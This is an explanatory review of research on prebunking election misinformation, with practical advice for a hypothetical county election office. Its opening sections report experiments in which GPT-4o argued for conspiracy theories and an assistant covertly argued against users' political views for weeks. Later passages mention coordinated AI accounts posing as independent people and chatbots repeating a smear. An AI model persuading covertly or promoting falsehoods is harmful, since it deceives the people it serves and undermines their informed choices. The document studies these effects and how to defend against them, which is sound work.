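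AI can also persuade people of falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. When GPT-4o argued for the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100, and when it argued against, belief fell by 12.9. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and its arguments as better. A second conversation that corrected the false claims then brought belief slightly below where it had started. This is encouraging for debunking, but every misled participant received the correction, and voters may not. The newer GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories.

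All of these people had agreed to talk with a chatbot that would argue with them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They gave 3,160 registered voters an AI assistant to use for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, some people's assistant quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved another group's attitudes by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points.

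The assistant had few chances to persuade anyone. The researchers paid people to have ten conversations a week and added features that encouraged talk about economics, but basic income never came up for 40% of them. As with advertisements, the exposure rate limits the effect.

The result applies less well to chatbots that contact voters first, because they can raise the subject themselves. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that campaign chatbots could give voters false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. Most voters probably ignore such messages, but the basic-income experiment did not measure how many would reply.

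### Warnings before a conversation

Two teams have tested warnings about persuasive chatbots. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) describes two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Orchinik and Rand told some participants that a language model can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. Everyone then talked with a model that tried to change their view on housing or another political topic. Trust in AI fell by less than a point out of 100, which could be chance. Telling people which side the model would take worked no better than the general warning.

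The warning, which was only a few sentences long, cut attitude change by 48% when the percentage reductions are averaged. In points, it removed about 2.1 from an average shift of 8.4, or a quarter. The 48% figure probably gives more weight to the larger housing experiment, where attitudes seem to have moved less to begin with.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared two kinds of disclosure among 1,500 UK adults, using a chatbot that argued on behalf of a campaign.

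| What people saw before and during the chat | Shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label didn't help because 98% to 99% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. This matters for policy because the European Union's AI Act has required providers since August 2026 to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. People can read such a notice without learning what the chatbot is for.

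These warnings contain a forewarning but no weakened dose or refutation. They worked well in the chatbot experiments, although in Carey's experiments a forewarning added nothing to facts about election security. This may be because Carey's readers were already getting the answer to the rumour, and few Americans needed to be told that people lie about elections. The people in the chatbot experiments had no other defence, and the warning may have told them something new.

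It is too early to rely on such warnings. People saw them just before the conversation, and neither team tested whether they still worked a day later. The topics were matters of opinion, and Orchinik and Rand say that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. Only the people running a chatbot can disclose its instructions, and someone trying to deceive voters won't. An election office could give the general warning without the operator's cooperation, but that warning might also make people resist honest chatbots, including the office's own. Neither experiment included an honest chatbot to test this.

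It is also unclear how well a full prebunk would work in a conversation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) notes that the evidence for prebunking comes mainly from static media, while a chatbot can mix manipulative replies with helpful ones. A chatbot can also raise a new objection each time a voter answers one, and in McGuire's first experiment, refutation alone did not protect students against new objections. A prebunk against a chatbot should therefore include supporting information.

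### Why a polite chatbot may pass the test

In principle, technique prebunks should suit AI content better than claim-specific ones. AI can produce new versions of a rumour faster than anyone can refute them, but the methods of manipulation recur. Inoculation also protects people against some arguments it didn't cover, according to a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains that *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites. Researchers call this umbrella protection.

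The most persuasive chatbots don't use the techniques that prebunks usually teach. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight styles of argument. Offering many facts and much evidence worked best, while appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than using no particular strategy. Lin's chatbots were also more persuasive when they used facts than when they discussed the candidates' personalities. Someone who had learned to spot scapegoating, fearmongering and false dichotomies could find none of them in a conversation like this.

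AI can mislead people with both inaccurate and accurate claims. In Hackenburg's conversations, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the most persuasive combinations of model and method made four times as many claims as average, and about 30% of those were inaccurate. When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only truthful arguments, its false claims nearly disappeared, yet belief in the conspiracy theories still rose by 4.6 points. This supports the objection that a propagandist can deceive people by choosing which true stories to report.

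A technique prebunk for chatbots would therefore have to teach people to ask what a chatbot is leaving out, much as Orchinik and Rand's warning did. It can't supply the missing fact, which a claim-specific prebunk can do if someone has guessed the subject in advance. For example, a voter who already knows how officials track mail ballots can use that knowledge to counter a fluent argument about stolen ones. So technique prebunks probably keep their advantage against bulk messages that use familiar tricks, but may lose it in conversations with chatbots.

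### Guo's playbook

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested a technique-based prebunk on AI-written falsehoods. They first used a language model to label the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, most of them false or misleading. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims, appeals to fear in 30%, and assertions that many other people agree in 21%. Conspiracy theories, fear and invented information tended to appear together in all 15 of the most common languages, which is the best argument for teaching techniques.

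In July 2026, the researchers recruited 749 American adults and randomly gave them one of five introductions:

- nothing
- a prompt to think about accuracy
- a lesson on 13 groups of strategies, how common each is and which go together, with three practice claims and feedback
- a reminder that using a persuasion strategy doesn't make a claim false
- the lesson and the reminder together, which the researchers call the full briefing

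Each person then rated how believable 20 short claims were, from 1 to 7. Seven were true and 13 were false, and AI had written all the false ones. The claims covered eight news topics, including allegations of election fraud. The researchers measured discernment as the gap between a person's average ratings of true and false claims.

| Full briefing compared with no briefing | Change in the gap, in points | Margin of error |
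|---|---|---|
| All claims | +0.23 (d = 0.15) | −0.12 to +0.58 |
| Claims on unfamiliar topics | +0.42 | +0.03 to +0.80 |
| Claims on familiar topics | +0.04 | −0.43 to +0.50 |

The average gain was not statistically significant. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of this size, which is close to what the European videos achieved in controlled tests. The larger gain on unfamiliar topics is plausible, because people who don't know the facts have to judge a claim by how it sounds. But people rated their familiarity after the briefing, which might have influenced their ratings, and the margin of error for this gain extends almost to zero.

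Belief in true claims averaged 5.08 or 5.09 in every group, while belief in false claims fell from 3.03 without a briefing to 2.80 with the full one. This is better than the results for *Bad News*. But the test of belief in true claims was easy, because many of them were dry facts that a lesson about emotional language gives nobody a reason to doubt, such as the theme of the 2024 World Economic Forum or the number of electoral votes Donald Trump won. Real news stories and campaign messages also use persuasion, and the experiment can't rule out that people would have doubted them.

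The false claims also suited the lesson. The model had received lists of the same strategies when writing about four-fifths of them, so they probably contained more of the taught strategies than other AI text would. Even so, people rarely used the lesson consciously. They named a taught strategy in only 4.1% of their explanations for ratings of false claims, compared with 1.3% without a briefing.

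The briefing would be hard to deliver to voters. People who got it took a median of 33 minutes to complete the study, compared with 26 for those who didn't. In the groups that had the strategy lesson, 85% of people finished the study, compared with 92% in the others, so those who finished the lesson may have been more motivated. The researchers did not follow up with participants later.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the playbook would help someone write more believable false claims, and it helped slightly. Simulated readers, which were AI models answering as particular Americans, rated the believability of ordinary AI-written false claims at 2.68 out of 7. The rating rose to 2.94 when the writing model had information on which strategies are common and which go together. False claims that had circulated about the same events were rated higher still, at 3.13. When the simulated readers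 got the full briefing, they rated the strongest AI-written claims 0.32 points below the original 2.68, so the briefing more than offset the gain from the playbook.

This result is weak evidence about voters. The same briefing improved the simulated readers' discernment by 1.29 points and real people's by 0.23, so it would probably cancel much less of the attacker's gain with real people. All 2,000 claims in the attacker test were false, so the test can't distinguish better judgement from general suspicion. The result is more relevant to platforms that use AI models to screen posts, provided the models get the reminder as well as the lesson. One of the two models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, became worse at telling true claims from false ones when it got the lesson alone.

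### What volume changes

AI makes each additional message cheap to produce. Shortly before the 2026 midterms, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that foreign operatives had cheaper ways to produce and spread deceptive messages while cooperation between the federal government and the states was weakening. The Iranian attempt to plant fabricated stories in small news outlets is an example of what high-volume deception can look like.

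AI's ability to produce many messages cheaply matters if repetition persuades people. Repeating a statement makes it feel truer. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to content with the same bias can move opinions and voting preferences further each time, based on experiments with simulated search results, tweets and a voice assistant. By contrast, weekly surveys in the basic-income experiment gave no clear sign that the effect built up, but the average person had only two or three relevant conversations in eight weeks.

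A hypothetical example shows how repetition could affect a prebunk's protection. Suppose that each time voters encounter a falsehood, 10% of those who don't yet believe it start to, and that a prebunk lowers this to 6%. After n encounters, the share who believe it is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is 0.10 without the prebunk and 0.06 with it.

| Times a voter meets the falsehood | Believe it without a prebunk | Believe it with a prebunk | Share of cases prevented |
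|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6% | 40% |
| 10 | 65% | 46% | 29% |
| 30 | 96% | 84% | 12% |

The model overstates the effect of repetition, because someone who has rejected a claim nine times will probably reject it a tenth time. But it illustrates why results from nearly all prebunking experiments, which measure a single exposure, may not apply to people who see a claim many times. In the model, the prebunk prevents the most cases at moderate repetition, with 19 prevented per 100 voters at 10 exposures, compared with 4 at one exposure and 12 at 30.

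The volume of fakes also changes how much harm suspicion does. In the earlier example, where 5% of messages were fake, a more suspicious voter rejected 19 genuine messages for each extra fake. If half of the messages were fake, the voter would reject one genuine message for each extra fake. General suspicion is therefore a poor defence in an ordinary election and a less poor one when fakes are very common, but an election office has no easy way to know which situation it is in.

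Coordinated accounts can make it look as though many people agree, which repetition by one source can't do. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warn that one operator could run many AI accounts that seem to be independent people reaching the same conclusion. Guo's lesson included claims that everybody agrees, but reading such a claim is different from seeing what looks like a crowd of neighbours agreeing. Prebunks teach people to judge a message, but here the deception is about who is sending it.

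### Choosing whom to prebunk

If an office can't reach everyone, it could try to reach the people through whom a falsehood would spread furthest. Furutani, Akiyama and colleagues (2025), in *Network Prebunking Problem*, turned this into a mathematical problem. In their model, a falsehood starts with a few accounts and passes along the links of a social network. When it reaches person v, they believe and share it with probability q. Otherwise, they recognise it as false and share a correction. A prebunk lowers the probability:

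q′ = (1 − ε) × q

Here ε is the strength of the prebunk for a given person. Someone with a 40% chance of believing the falsehood and an ε of 0.25 would have a 30% chance after the prebunk. The task is to choose a fixed number of people to prebunk so that as few people as possible share the falsehood.

Finding the best group is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. But each person adds less protection to a larger group than to a smaller one, so repeatedly adding the most useful person comes close to the best result. This is slow on big networks, so the researchers designed a faster approximation. In simulations on real social networks, the approximation reduced the spread of misinformation more than simpler rules did, even when the model's numbers were uncertain.

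The model's assumptions favour prebunking. Everyone who sees through the falsehood shares a correction, and anyone who hears the correction first always believes it. One prebunk can therefore protect many other people. Real people often scroll past a falsehood without saying anything, and the researchers acknowledge that some would reject a correction for ideological reasons. The model also assumes that protection doesn't fade between the prebunk and the falsehood.

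An election office would struggle to target well-connected people for prebunking. It doesn't have a map of who follows whom, and, as the X experiment found, advertisements may reach few of the people on a list. Ranking citizens by influence in order to send them government messages would also raise privacy objections. Coordinated AI accounts weaken the strategy further, because it works when a falsehood has to pass through well-connected people, and an operator with accounts in every part of a network doesn't need them.

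### Combinations without a test

| AI content | Closest test of a defence | What nobody seems to have tested |
|---|---|---|
| False claims in bulk, each read once | Guo and colleagues: no significant average gain, some on unfamiliar topics | Whether the gain lasts or affects sharing |
| Personalised advertisements | Carrella and colleagues: warning had no effect | A prebunk with a refutation |
| Persuasive chatbot, policy opinions | Orchinik and Rand; Rauchfleisch and Jungherr: smaller shifts after a warning | A warning given days earlier |
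| Chatbot promoting a false claim about an election | None | Any prebunk |
| Fabricated notice with the voter's own details | None | Any prebunk |
| The same falsehood many times | None | Whether a prebunk survives repetition, and whether boosters help |
| Coordinated AI accounts | Furutani and colleagues: simulation only | Any prebunk on real people |

The reasons are partly ethical. Guo's team used simulated readers for the attacker test partly because it needed more deliberately persuasive false content than they thought appropriate to show participants. Researchers can show people persuasive falsehoods and correct them afterwards, as Costello's team did, but a realistic test of a fake polling-place notice would risk stopping someone from voting unless it was held well away from a real election.

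## What should election officials tell voters before a fake appears?

Election officials should tell voters when, where and how to vote, how the office announces changes, and one place to check anything they hear. They can do this before a fake appears because the same falsehoods return even when the technology is new. There is fairly good evidence that such facts work against rumours of fraud. Nobody seems to have tested them against a fabricated notice, so advice about fake texts and calls has to rely on related experiments and judgement.

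### What officials can foresee

In October 2026 the Brennan Center published *Anticipating Election Misinformation in the 2026 Midterms* (Brouard and Harper, 2026), a list of misleading claims that voters were likely to see. The list is based on the premise that election misinformation often follows the same pattern every cycle, and the centre's older work supports this. Its 2020 list began with the claim that voter fraud is rampant, and after the 2022 midterms the centre found that prominent election deniers kept returning to the same few stories. In 2026 President Trump and his allies were again warning of votes by non-citizens, according to WHYY's *Voting by noncitizens is extremely rare*.

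Most of the falsehoods in the table circulated around the 2026 midterms, but the first comes from 2024. The Associated Press checked the ones about machines and ballots in *Misinformation about voting spreads just before Election Day* (2026).

| Subject | Falsehood | Fact an office can publish weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to vote | Voting in the primary uses up your vote for November | You can vote in both |
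| Place | Your polling place has moved | How the office announces a move, and where to check |
| Eligibility | Non-citizens vote in large numbers | How the office checks the rolls, and the penalties |
| Machines | Touchscreens switch votes to the other party | You can change a selection and review it before you submit your ballot |
| Ballots | A poll worker's mark disqualifies your ballot | Which marks workers make, and why |
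| Counting | A lead that shrinks overnight is proof of fraud | Which ballots the office counts last |

These facts differ from place to place, which is a good reason for local offices to write the messages. Election workers in Illinois initial every ballot before handing it out, while in many North Carolina counties they write "P" on provisional ballots and "A" on absentee ones. Rivas (2026) explains in *Trump and his allies will lie about voting on Election Day* that 15 states and Washington, D.C., accept at least some mail ballots that arrive after election day, while the other 35 states generally do not. A national message that gave one rule for late ballots would therefore be wrong in some states.

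Facts can also go out of date. Before the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that states could keep accepting ballots that arrive late, an office that had printed a leaflet about them risked having to withdraw it. Officials should probably explain recent changes first. The Brennan Center traces many false claims about mail voting to 2020, when states expanded it quickly and the public knew little about how it worked.

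Election officials can foresee some kinds of problems without knowing when or where they will happen. Any county can, for example, tell voters in September what will happen to their ballots if the scanners fail on election day. On election day in 2026, a programming glitch stopped scanners across Westchester County, New York, from accepting paper ballots. Voters put their ballots in secure bags for workers to process later, and people online quickly called it a Democratic plot, according to the Associated Press's *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026).

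A deepfake of a candidate is much harder to prepare for, because nobody knows what the candidate will seem to say, and an election office can't vouch for a candidate's views. But officials can rebut in advance any false advice about voting that the deepfake might give, without knowing whose voice will be faked.

### The New Hampshire robocall

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It included his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey", according to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. The voice asked Democrats to save their vote for November, saying it "makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday". The caller ID falsely showed a number connected with a prominent New Hampshire Democrat, according to the League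 of Women Voters, which supported a civil case over the calls.

Within a day, on Monday morning, the state attorney general's office announced that the voice appeared to be artificial, told voters to disregard the message and opened an investigation. It added that people could vote in both the primary and the general election, NBC10 Boston reported.

The legal response took much longer. Investigators had identified the source of the calls by 6 February, when 51 attorneys general sent a warning letter to a company allegedly involved. In May a grand jury indicted Steven Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million in September 2024. But in June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every charge, even though he had admitted creating the calls, New Hampshire Public Radio reported in *Political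 operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). In the civil case, three companies settled, and two of them acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters". The case ended with a court order against Kramer.

Nobody knows how many people stayed at home because of the call. According to Fortune (2024), Kramer argued that it had not suppressed turnout, since Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. A wide margin is poor evidence for that, because it shows only how the votes split.

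New Hampshire's correction was good, but it was a debunk, and officials had about a day to get it to everyone who had heard the call. They could have told voters weeks earlier, in any official mailing, that voting in a primary never stops anyone from voting in November. Knowing this would also have protected voters who were sure they had heard Biden, which matters because most listeners mistake a cloned voice for the real one.

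### Fake texts in 2026

Officials dealt with simpler notices in 2026. In September, Rhode Island's Department of State warned voters about a suspicious text on voter registration that the state had not authorised, according to Now 93.3's *RI Department Of State Warns Voters About Suspicious Registration Text* (2026).

On election day, some voters in Fulton County, Georgia, received texts about changes to their polling places. The county posted that it had not sent them and directed voters to the state's My Voter page or a county phone number. Townhall's *Here We Go Again* (2026) reproduces the post and notes that nobody knew how many people had received the texts. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, spoke of "a few voters". 95.5 WSB's *Brad Raffensperger warns about misleading text messages targeting voters* (2026) carried his warning at 4:38 p.m., when polls were due to close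 at 7.

There is no sign that anyone used AI to write the Georgia texts, and a one-line message doesn't require it. Election watchdogs told the Associated Press that they could not tell who had sent them or whether the sender meant to deceive anyone. An honest group with an out-of-date list of polling places could have sent similar ones. Officials should therefore avoid calling every wrong text an attack, and should give advice that protects voters from mistakes as well as lies.

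### Writing Alder County's message

The invented Alder County expects the same fake as Fulton County, a text about a polling place that has not moved. An earlier version of its prebunk opened with a forewarning and quoted a sample of the fake. A better version would read:

> If your polling place changes, we will post you a letter. In an emergency, we will also put a sign on the door. We never announce a change by text or phone. You may still get a false message about where to vote. To check, call the number on your voter card.

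| Choice | Closest evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Open with facts | In Carey's third experiment, facts without a forewarning raised confidence in elections and lowered belief in fraud | Good for rumours of fraud, none for notices |
| Keep one short forewarning that blames nobody | It added nothing to facts about fraud and may have put Republicans off, but similar warnings weakened persuasive chatbots | Mixed |
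| Leave out the sample fake | Reading a refuted objection slightly weakened students' beliefs | Weak |
| Describe a genuine announcement | Feedback helped players of *Bad News* recognise real news | Indirect |
| Give one place to check instead of urging suspicion | General warnings made people doubt true information too | Good against general warnings, indirect for the phone number |

Leaving out the sample is the most debatable choice. Repeating an unfamiliar falsehood can do net harm when few readers would otherwise have seen it, as with a fake text that reaches "a few voters". But in inoculation theory the weakened dose produces much of the resistance, and both versions of Carey's prebunk showed readers the rumour. If the same text were already spreading in the next county, Alder County would have a better reason to quote it, with the false address removed.

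The message keeps the forewarning because a voter who has never heard of fake election texts has no reason to be on guard, whereas Carey's participants had heard fraud claims for years. This is a judgement, and the county would lose little by leaving the forewarning out.

The sentence about emergencies is needed because polling places sometimes move at the last minute. On the day of the Fulton texts, PolitiFact's fact-checkers reminded voters that flooding in Florida had forced some relocations. If Alder County promises never to use texts and then has to text people about a flood, it will have taught them to ignore a true message. So before publishing anything, the staff need to decide how they would announce an emergency move. An office that already texts voters could instead promise that its texts will never contain a new polling place address.

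The facts should also be new to voters. In Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts*, Brendan Nyhan, one of Carey's co-authors, attributes the effect of prebunking to its "novel facts" about election security. Few voters are likely to know how their county announces a polling place move, so explaining that would tell them something new, which "Beware of misinformation" does not.

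### Who sends it, and by what route

The county elections office should send the message in its own name, because it decides where people vote. Pamela Smith of Verified Voting, a nonpartisan group that works on election technology, told the Associated Press that voters should rely on their local election official, not on friends or relatives on Facebook. Surveys find that people tend to have more confidence in their own county's handling of ballots than in the national count, which gives some support for a local sender.

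Mail is probably the best way to send the first message. The office can print the five sentences on the card or sample ballot it already mails to registered voters, so the extra cost is small and the message doesn't depend on someone choosing to watch an advertisement. Nobody has measured how many voters read such a card. Mail also gives voters the phone number before a forger can offer a different one. Voters should dial that number themselves, because caller ID is easy to fake, as the New Hampshire call showed.

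The county should not send its reminders by text, even though texts are cheap and people read them quickly. A voter who has received two genuine texts from the county is more likely to believe a fake third one. This advice is based only on judgement.

### When to send it

Suppose early voting in Alder County starts 21 days before election day, and each message makes the people who see it 10 percentage points better at rejecting the fake text. Suppose also that this gain halves every 15 days, roughly what the climate text in the experiments by Maertens and colleagues suggests. The figures in the table are invented, based on these assumptions.

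| Days before election day | What the county does | Gain just before | Gain just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Posts the card with the full message | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | Explains in a local newspaper or leaflet how it chooses polling places and notifies voters | 5.2 | 10 |
| 2 | Repeats the key facts and the phone number on local radio and television | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0 | Opens the polls | 9.1 | – |

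With only the card, the gain on election day would be 3.3 points. The table overstates the plan's benefit because it is based on the same people seeing all three messages and a reminder restoring the whole effect. A realistic gain averaged over all voters would be much smaller.

The booster explains the facts in a new way, as the most effective booster in experiments by Maertens and colleagues did. Their booster was a video about emotional manipulation, so it is only weak evidence for this approach.

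If the county can afford only one message, it should send it the weekend before the election. The New Hampshire call and the fake recording in Slovakia both appeared two days before the vote, and the Fulton texts arrived on election day. Three cases are not many, but a forger has an obvious reason to wait until officials have little time to reply. This timing leaves early voters unprotected.

Officials should explain other facts at other times. *An Election Rumoring Timeline*, by the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, divides an election into eight phases, each with its own events and uncertainties that feed rumours. The Rhode Island text arrived more than six weeks before the vote, so an office should explain by late summer how to check a registration. An explanation of slow counting is most useful in the last few days before the vote and on election night, so Arizona's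 40-second video on that subject would suit this period.

### Voters the message may miss

**People who read another language** need more than a translation. The European videos did not work equally well in every country. Alder County's message should translate better than a cartoon about manipulation because it consists of plain facts. But the number on the card has to connect to someone who speaks the language, or the advice to check is useless. Community radio stations and churches may reach people who don't see the county's post, but none of the election experiments tested them as messengers.

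With older people in mind, officials have reason to warn about phone calls as well as text messages, since a robocall can reach someone who never reads texts. They also have reason to give a phone number, because a web page doesn't help a voter without internet access. Raffensperger advised voters to visit a web page, while Fulton County gave both a web page and a phone number. The evidence on age is slight, because the European campaign for people aged 45 and over taught manipulation techniques rather than facts about voting.

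**People who distrust officials** are the hardest to reach, and wording matters more for them. Rivas lists many of the facts an election office would want to publish before election night, but writes for a partisan website under a headline accusing Trump and his allies of lying. An office should publish the facts without the accusation, since even the vague accusation in Carey's forewarning may have put Republicans off.

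Voters may also hear officials contradicted by someone they trust more. Days before the 2026 vote, PBS NewsHour shared an explanation that it is normal to go to bed without knowing who has won a congressional race, and a White House account replied, "No, it isn't."

A county could ask the local chairs of both parties, well before the election, to agree to repeat its key facts, because it cannot win that argument with a better leaflet. The nearest evidence comes from Carey's first experiment, in which Republican officials' statements had an effect on Republicans. Those officials were speaking about a finished election, so the effect may not carry over. In Westchester, the Republican congressman Mike Lawler, whose own seat was at stake, told reporters that there were "no shenanigans", and he and his Democratic challenger, Cait Conley, both urged people to vote. Nobody measured whether this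 reassured anyone, but an election office would hope to arrange statements like these beforehand.

### Tests of official messages

Researchers have rarely evaluated what election offices send. Arizona's video comes closest, although Lockhart and colleagues tested it mostly on people from other states.

The Brennan Center tested the wording of possible messages in 2024 with Swayable, a company that measures how audiences respond to messages. On non-citizen voting, it compared three:

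- States have several systems to deter it, and offenders face prison and deportation.
- The state belongs to a registration compact that helps keep its voter files accurate.
- The names and addresses of everyone who votes are public, and offenders face prison and deportation.

The first communicated the facts most effectively, though results differed by region and demographic group. It is also the easiest for most offices to use, because not every state belongs to such a compact. The test compared wordings and can't show how long any of them worked. An office might hesitate to use the threat of deportation, which could frighten naturalised citizens who are entitled to vote.

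One piece of evidence concerns ballot tracking, a service that election offices actually provide. In Georgia, Colorado and California, people who tracked their mail ballots with a free online tool in 2022 had more confidence in elections than mail voters who did not, according to The Journalist's Resource. Tracking gives voters a fact about their own ballot, which should be more convincing than a general account of security. But voters chose whether to use the tool, and those who did may already have been more confident or more organised.

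Even this kind of comparison is missing for fabricated notices. Neither Rhode Island nor Georgia seems to have published how many voters saw its warning, or whether anyone who received a false text in Fulton County went to the wrong building.

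## What should election offices have in place before fakes circulate?

Election offices need a website, phone number and social media accounts that voters already recognise as genuine. They also need a rehearsed procedure for checking suspicious messages and responding within hours. A prebunk that tells voters to call the office fails if nobody answers or if staff don't know whether the message is real.

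Hardly anyone has evaluated these preparations. The advice comes from official guides, rehearsals and past incidents, and nobody seems to have compared offices that prepared with those that did not.

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on election day a voter calls Alder County about a text saying that their polling place has moved. If the office has prepared, the morning might go like this (the times are invented):

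| Time | What the office does | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A clerk checks the list of polling places and tells the voter that the text is false | Enough people on the phones, and a current list |
| 9:10 | The clerk asks colleagues and the state whether anyone sent it | A message group that everyone has already joined |
| 9:30 | The deputy clerk publishes a correction | A draft with blanks, and permission to publish without a meeting |
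| 9:40 | Staff send it to newsrooms, poll workers and neighbouring counties | A contact list |
| 10:00 | Someone puts up a sign at the false address | Spare signs and a driver |
| 10:15 | Staff report the text to phone carriers | The right form or phone number for each carrier |

A sign at the wrong building may be the most useful step, because it reaches voters who believed the fake text and went there, whether or not they saw the correction. It doesn't help against a fake about the election date, or one telling people they are not on the voter roll.

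### A web address voters can recognise

In the United States, only government bodies can register a web address that ends in .gov, while almost anyone can buy one that ends in .com. A county that uses .gov for its website and email can teach voters to spot imitations by checking whether the address ends in .gov. The ending matters because a forger can put "gov" in the middle of a .com address.

A lookalike website copies a real site's design under a similar address. It makes a fake text message more convincing because a voter who follows the link sees the county's seal and colours. In January 2026, the security firm Check Point counted about 1,300 newly registered addresses containing "election" and about 2,957 containing "vote", according to PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026). Together, that is up to 137 a day.

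Those figures don't measure how many fakes there were. Campaigns, news sites and voter groups register such addresses too, and a simple search for "election" or "vote" would also catch "selection" and "devoted". It would miss an imitation of Alder County's site that used neither word. The county has an easier task than Check Point because it can search new registrations for its own name every week. It can also buy the most obvious variants of its own address and learn in advance how to report a fake to the company that hosts it.

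People need a similar way to check the office's social media accounts. In 2023 CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, advised people to look for a platform's blue or grey checkmark, but X had already begun selling blue ones to anyone who subscribed. A more reliable method is for the office to list its real accounts on its .gov site. The office should also protect those accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, because someone who takes over a real account can use it to impersonate the office.

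### A page for rumours, and drafts to fill it

A rumour page gives voters and journalists one place to find and quote answers to false claims. CISA's *Rumor Control Page Start-Up Guide* (2023) recommends starting each entry with the fact, then giving the rumour in one sentence and explaining why it is wrong, with links to independent sources. It also advises offices to answer common questions before any rumour appears, which makes the page a prebunk.

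Carey's experiments used text from CISA's rumour page and support the content of such pages, but an election office can't make anyone visit one. The page is probably more useful to reporters and voters who are already suspicious than to people who believe the rumour.

CISA's guide has a checklist of 14 yes-or-no questions for deciding whether to answer a rumour, such as whether it is trending or whether traditional media are reporting it. The guide advises offices to discuss responding if most answers are yes. This suits rumours about fraud, since answering an obscure one can spread it, but it works badly for fabricated notices. The texts that reached some Fulton County voters on election day in 2026 would have scored about six out of 14 when they first appeared. They weren't trending anywhere, even though the county knew the facts, the subject was its own polling places, the texts told people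 what to do, people were voting that day, and the county's reputation was at risk.

CISA invites offices to add their own criteria for when to respond. A good one would be that the office answers every false instruction about when, where or how to vote, however few people have seen it. The office can limit the risk of spreading the falsehood by publishing the correct information without repeating the false version.

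Draft statements save the most time when the office has already agreed on them. A lawyer can approve the wording in August and a translator can finish the other languages, so staff only need to add a place and time when a fake appears. Someone also needs the authority to publish outside office hours, such as on a Sunday evening. The first statement can be short if it says an update will follow.

Many drafts already exist. CISA's *Election Security Rumor vs. Reality* explained that when scanners fail, officials store the paper ballots securely and count them later, because the paper is the official record. This was the right answer to the rumours in Westchester County in 2026, but the Trump administration had already removed the page. An office that relies on another body's text should therefore keep its own copy.

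### Confirming that a call or notice is real

Some fakes target election staff, and a prebunk for voters doesn't help against them. In an Arizona rehearsal, organisers used a cloned voice of a state official to tell county offices to keep polling places open because of a court order that didn't exist. Staff who obeyed would have broken the rules, but if the order had been genuine, ignoring it would have meant turning voters away.

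Most listeners mistake a cloned voice for the real person, so hanging up and calling back on a number from a printed list is a better defence than judging the voice. The office can also require a second person's agreement and a written copy of the order for anything that changes where or when people vote. These rules need to apply to the most senior people too, because a forger would copy their voices.

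Journalists also need a quick way to check whether a notice is genuine. The office can give newsrooms a phone number that someone answers at night and at weekends, and post every official notice on a dated public list that reporters can search. But if staff forget to post a genuine notice, its absence from the list will make it look fake.

### Whom to call

The New Hampshire robocall displayed a number connected with a real person. If Alder County never makes calls from its public hotline, it can ask phone carriers to block any call that displays the hotline's number. The county has to make this request weeks before the vote, and blocking doesn't stop a forger from using a different number.

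**Social media platforms.** In 2020, election officials of both parties flagged viral falsehoods to the federal agency CISA, which passed them on to the platforms. The Colorado television station KRDO reported in late 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office, that CISA had stopped after Republican attorneys general sued, accusing it of censorship. A county now has to find each platform's reporting form or a named contact itself, ideally through its state.

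**AI companies.** Voters increasingly ask chatbots about elections, so a fake can reach them through a chatbot's answer. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. Alder County couldn't have answered those because they were about a candidate, but it would be the best body to correct a chatbot that gave out a false polling place.

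The leading AI companies set up election teams for the 2026 vote. *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* (Newton, 2026), published on election day, described them as a return to an old playbook. Two weeks earlier, senior lawmakers had asked social media companies and AI developers for stronger safeguards against false voting information (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*). The companies' teams can help a county only if it knows how to reach them, and the United States has thousands of election offices.

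### Rehearsals

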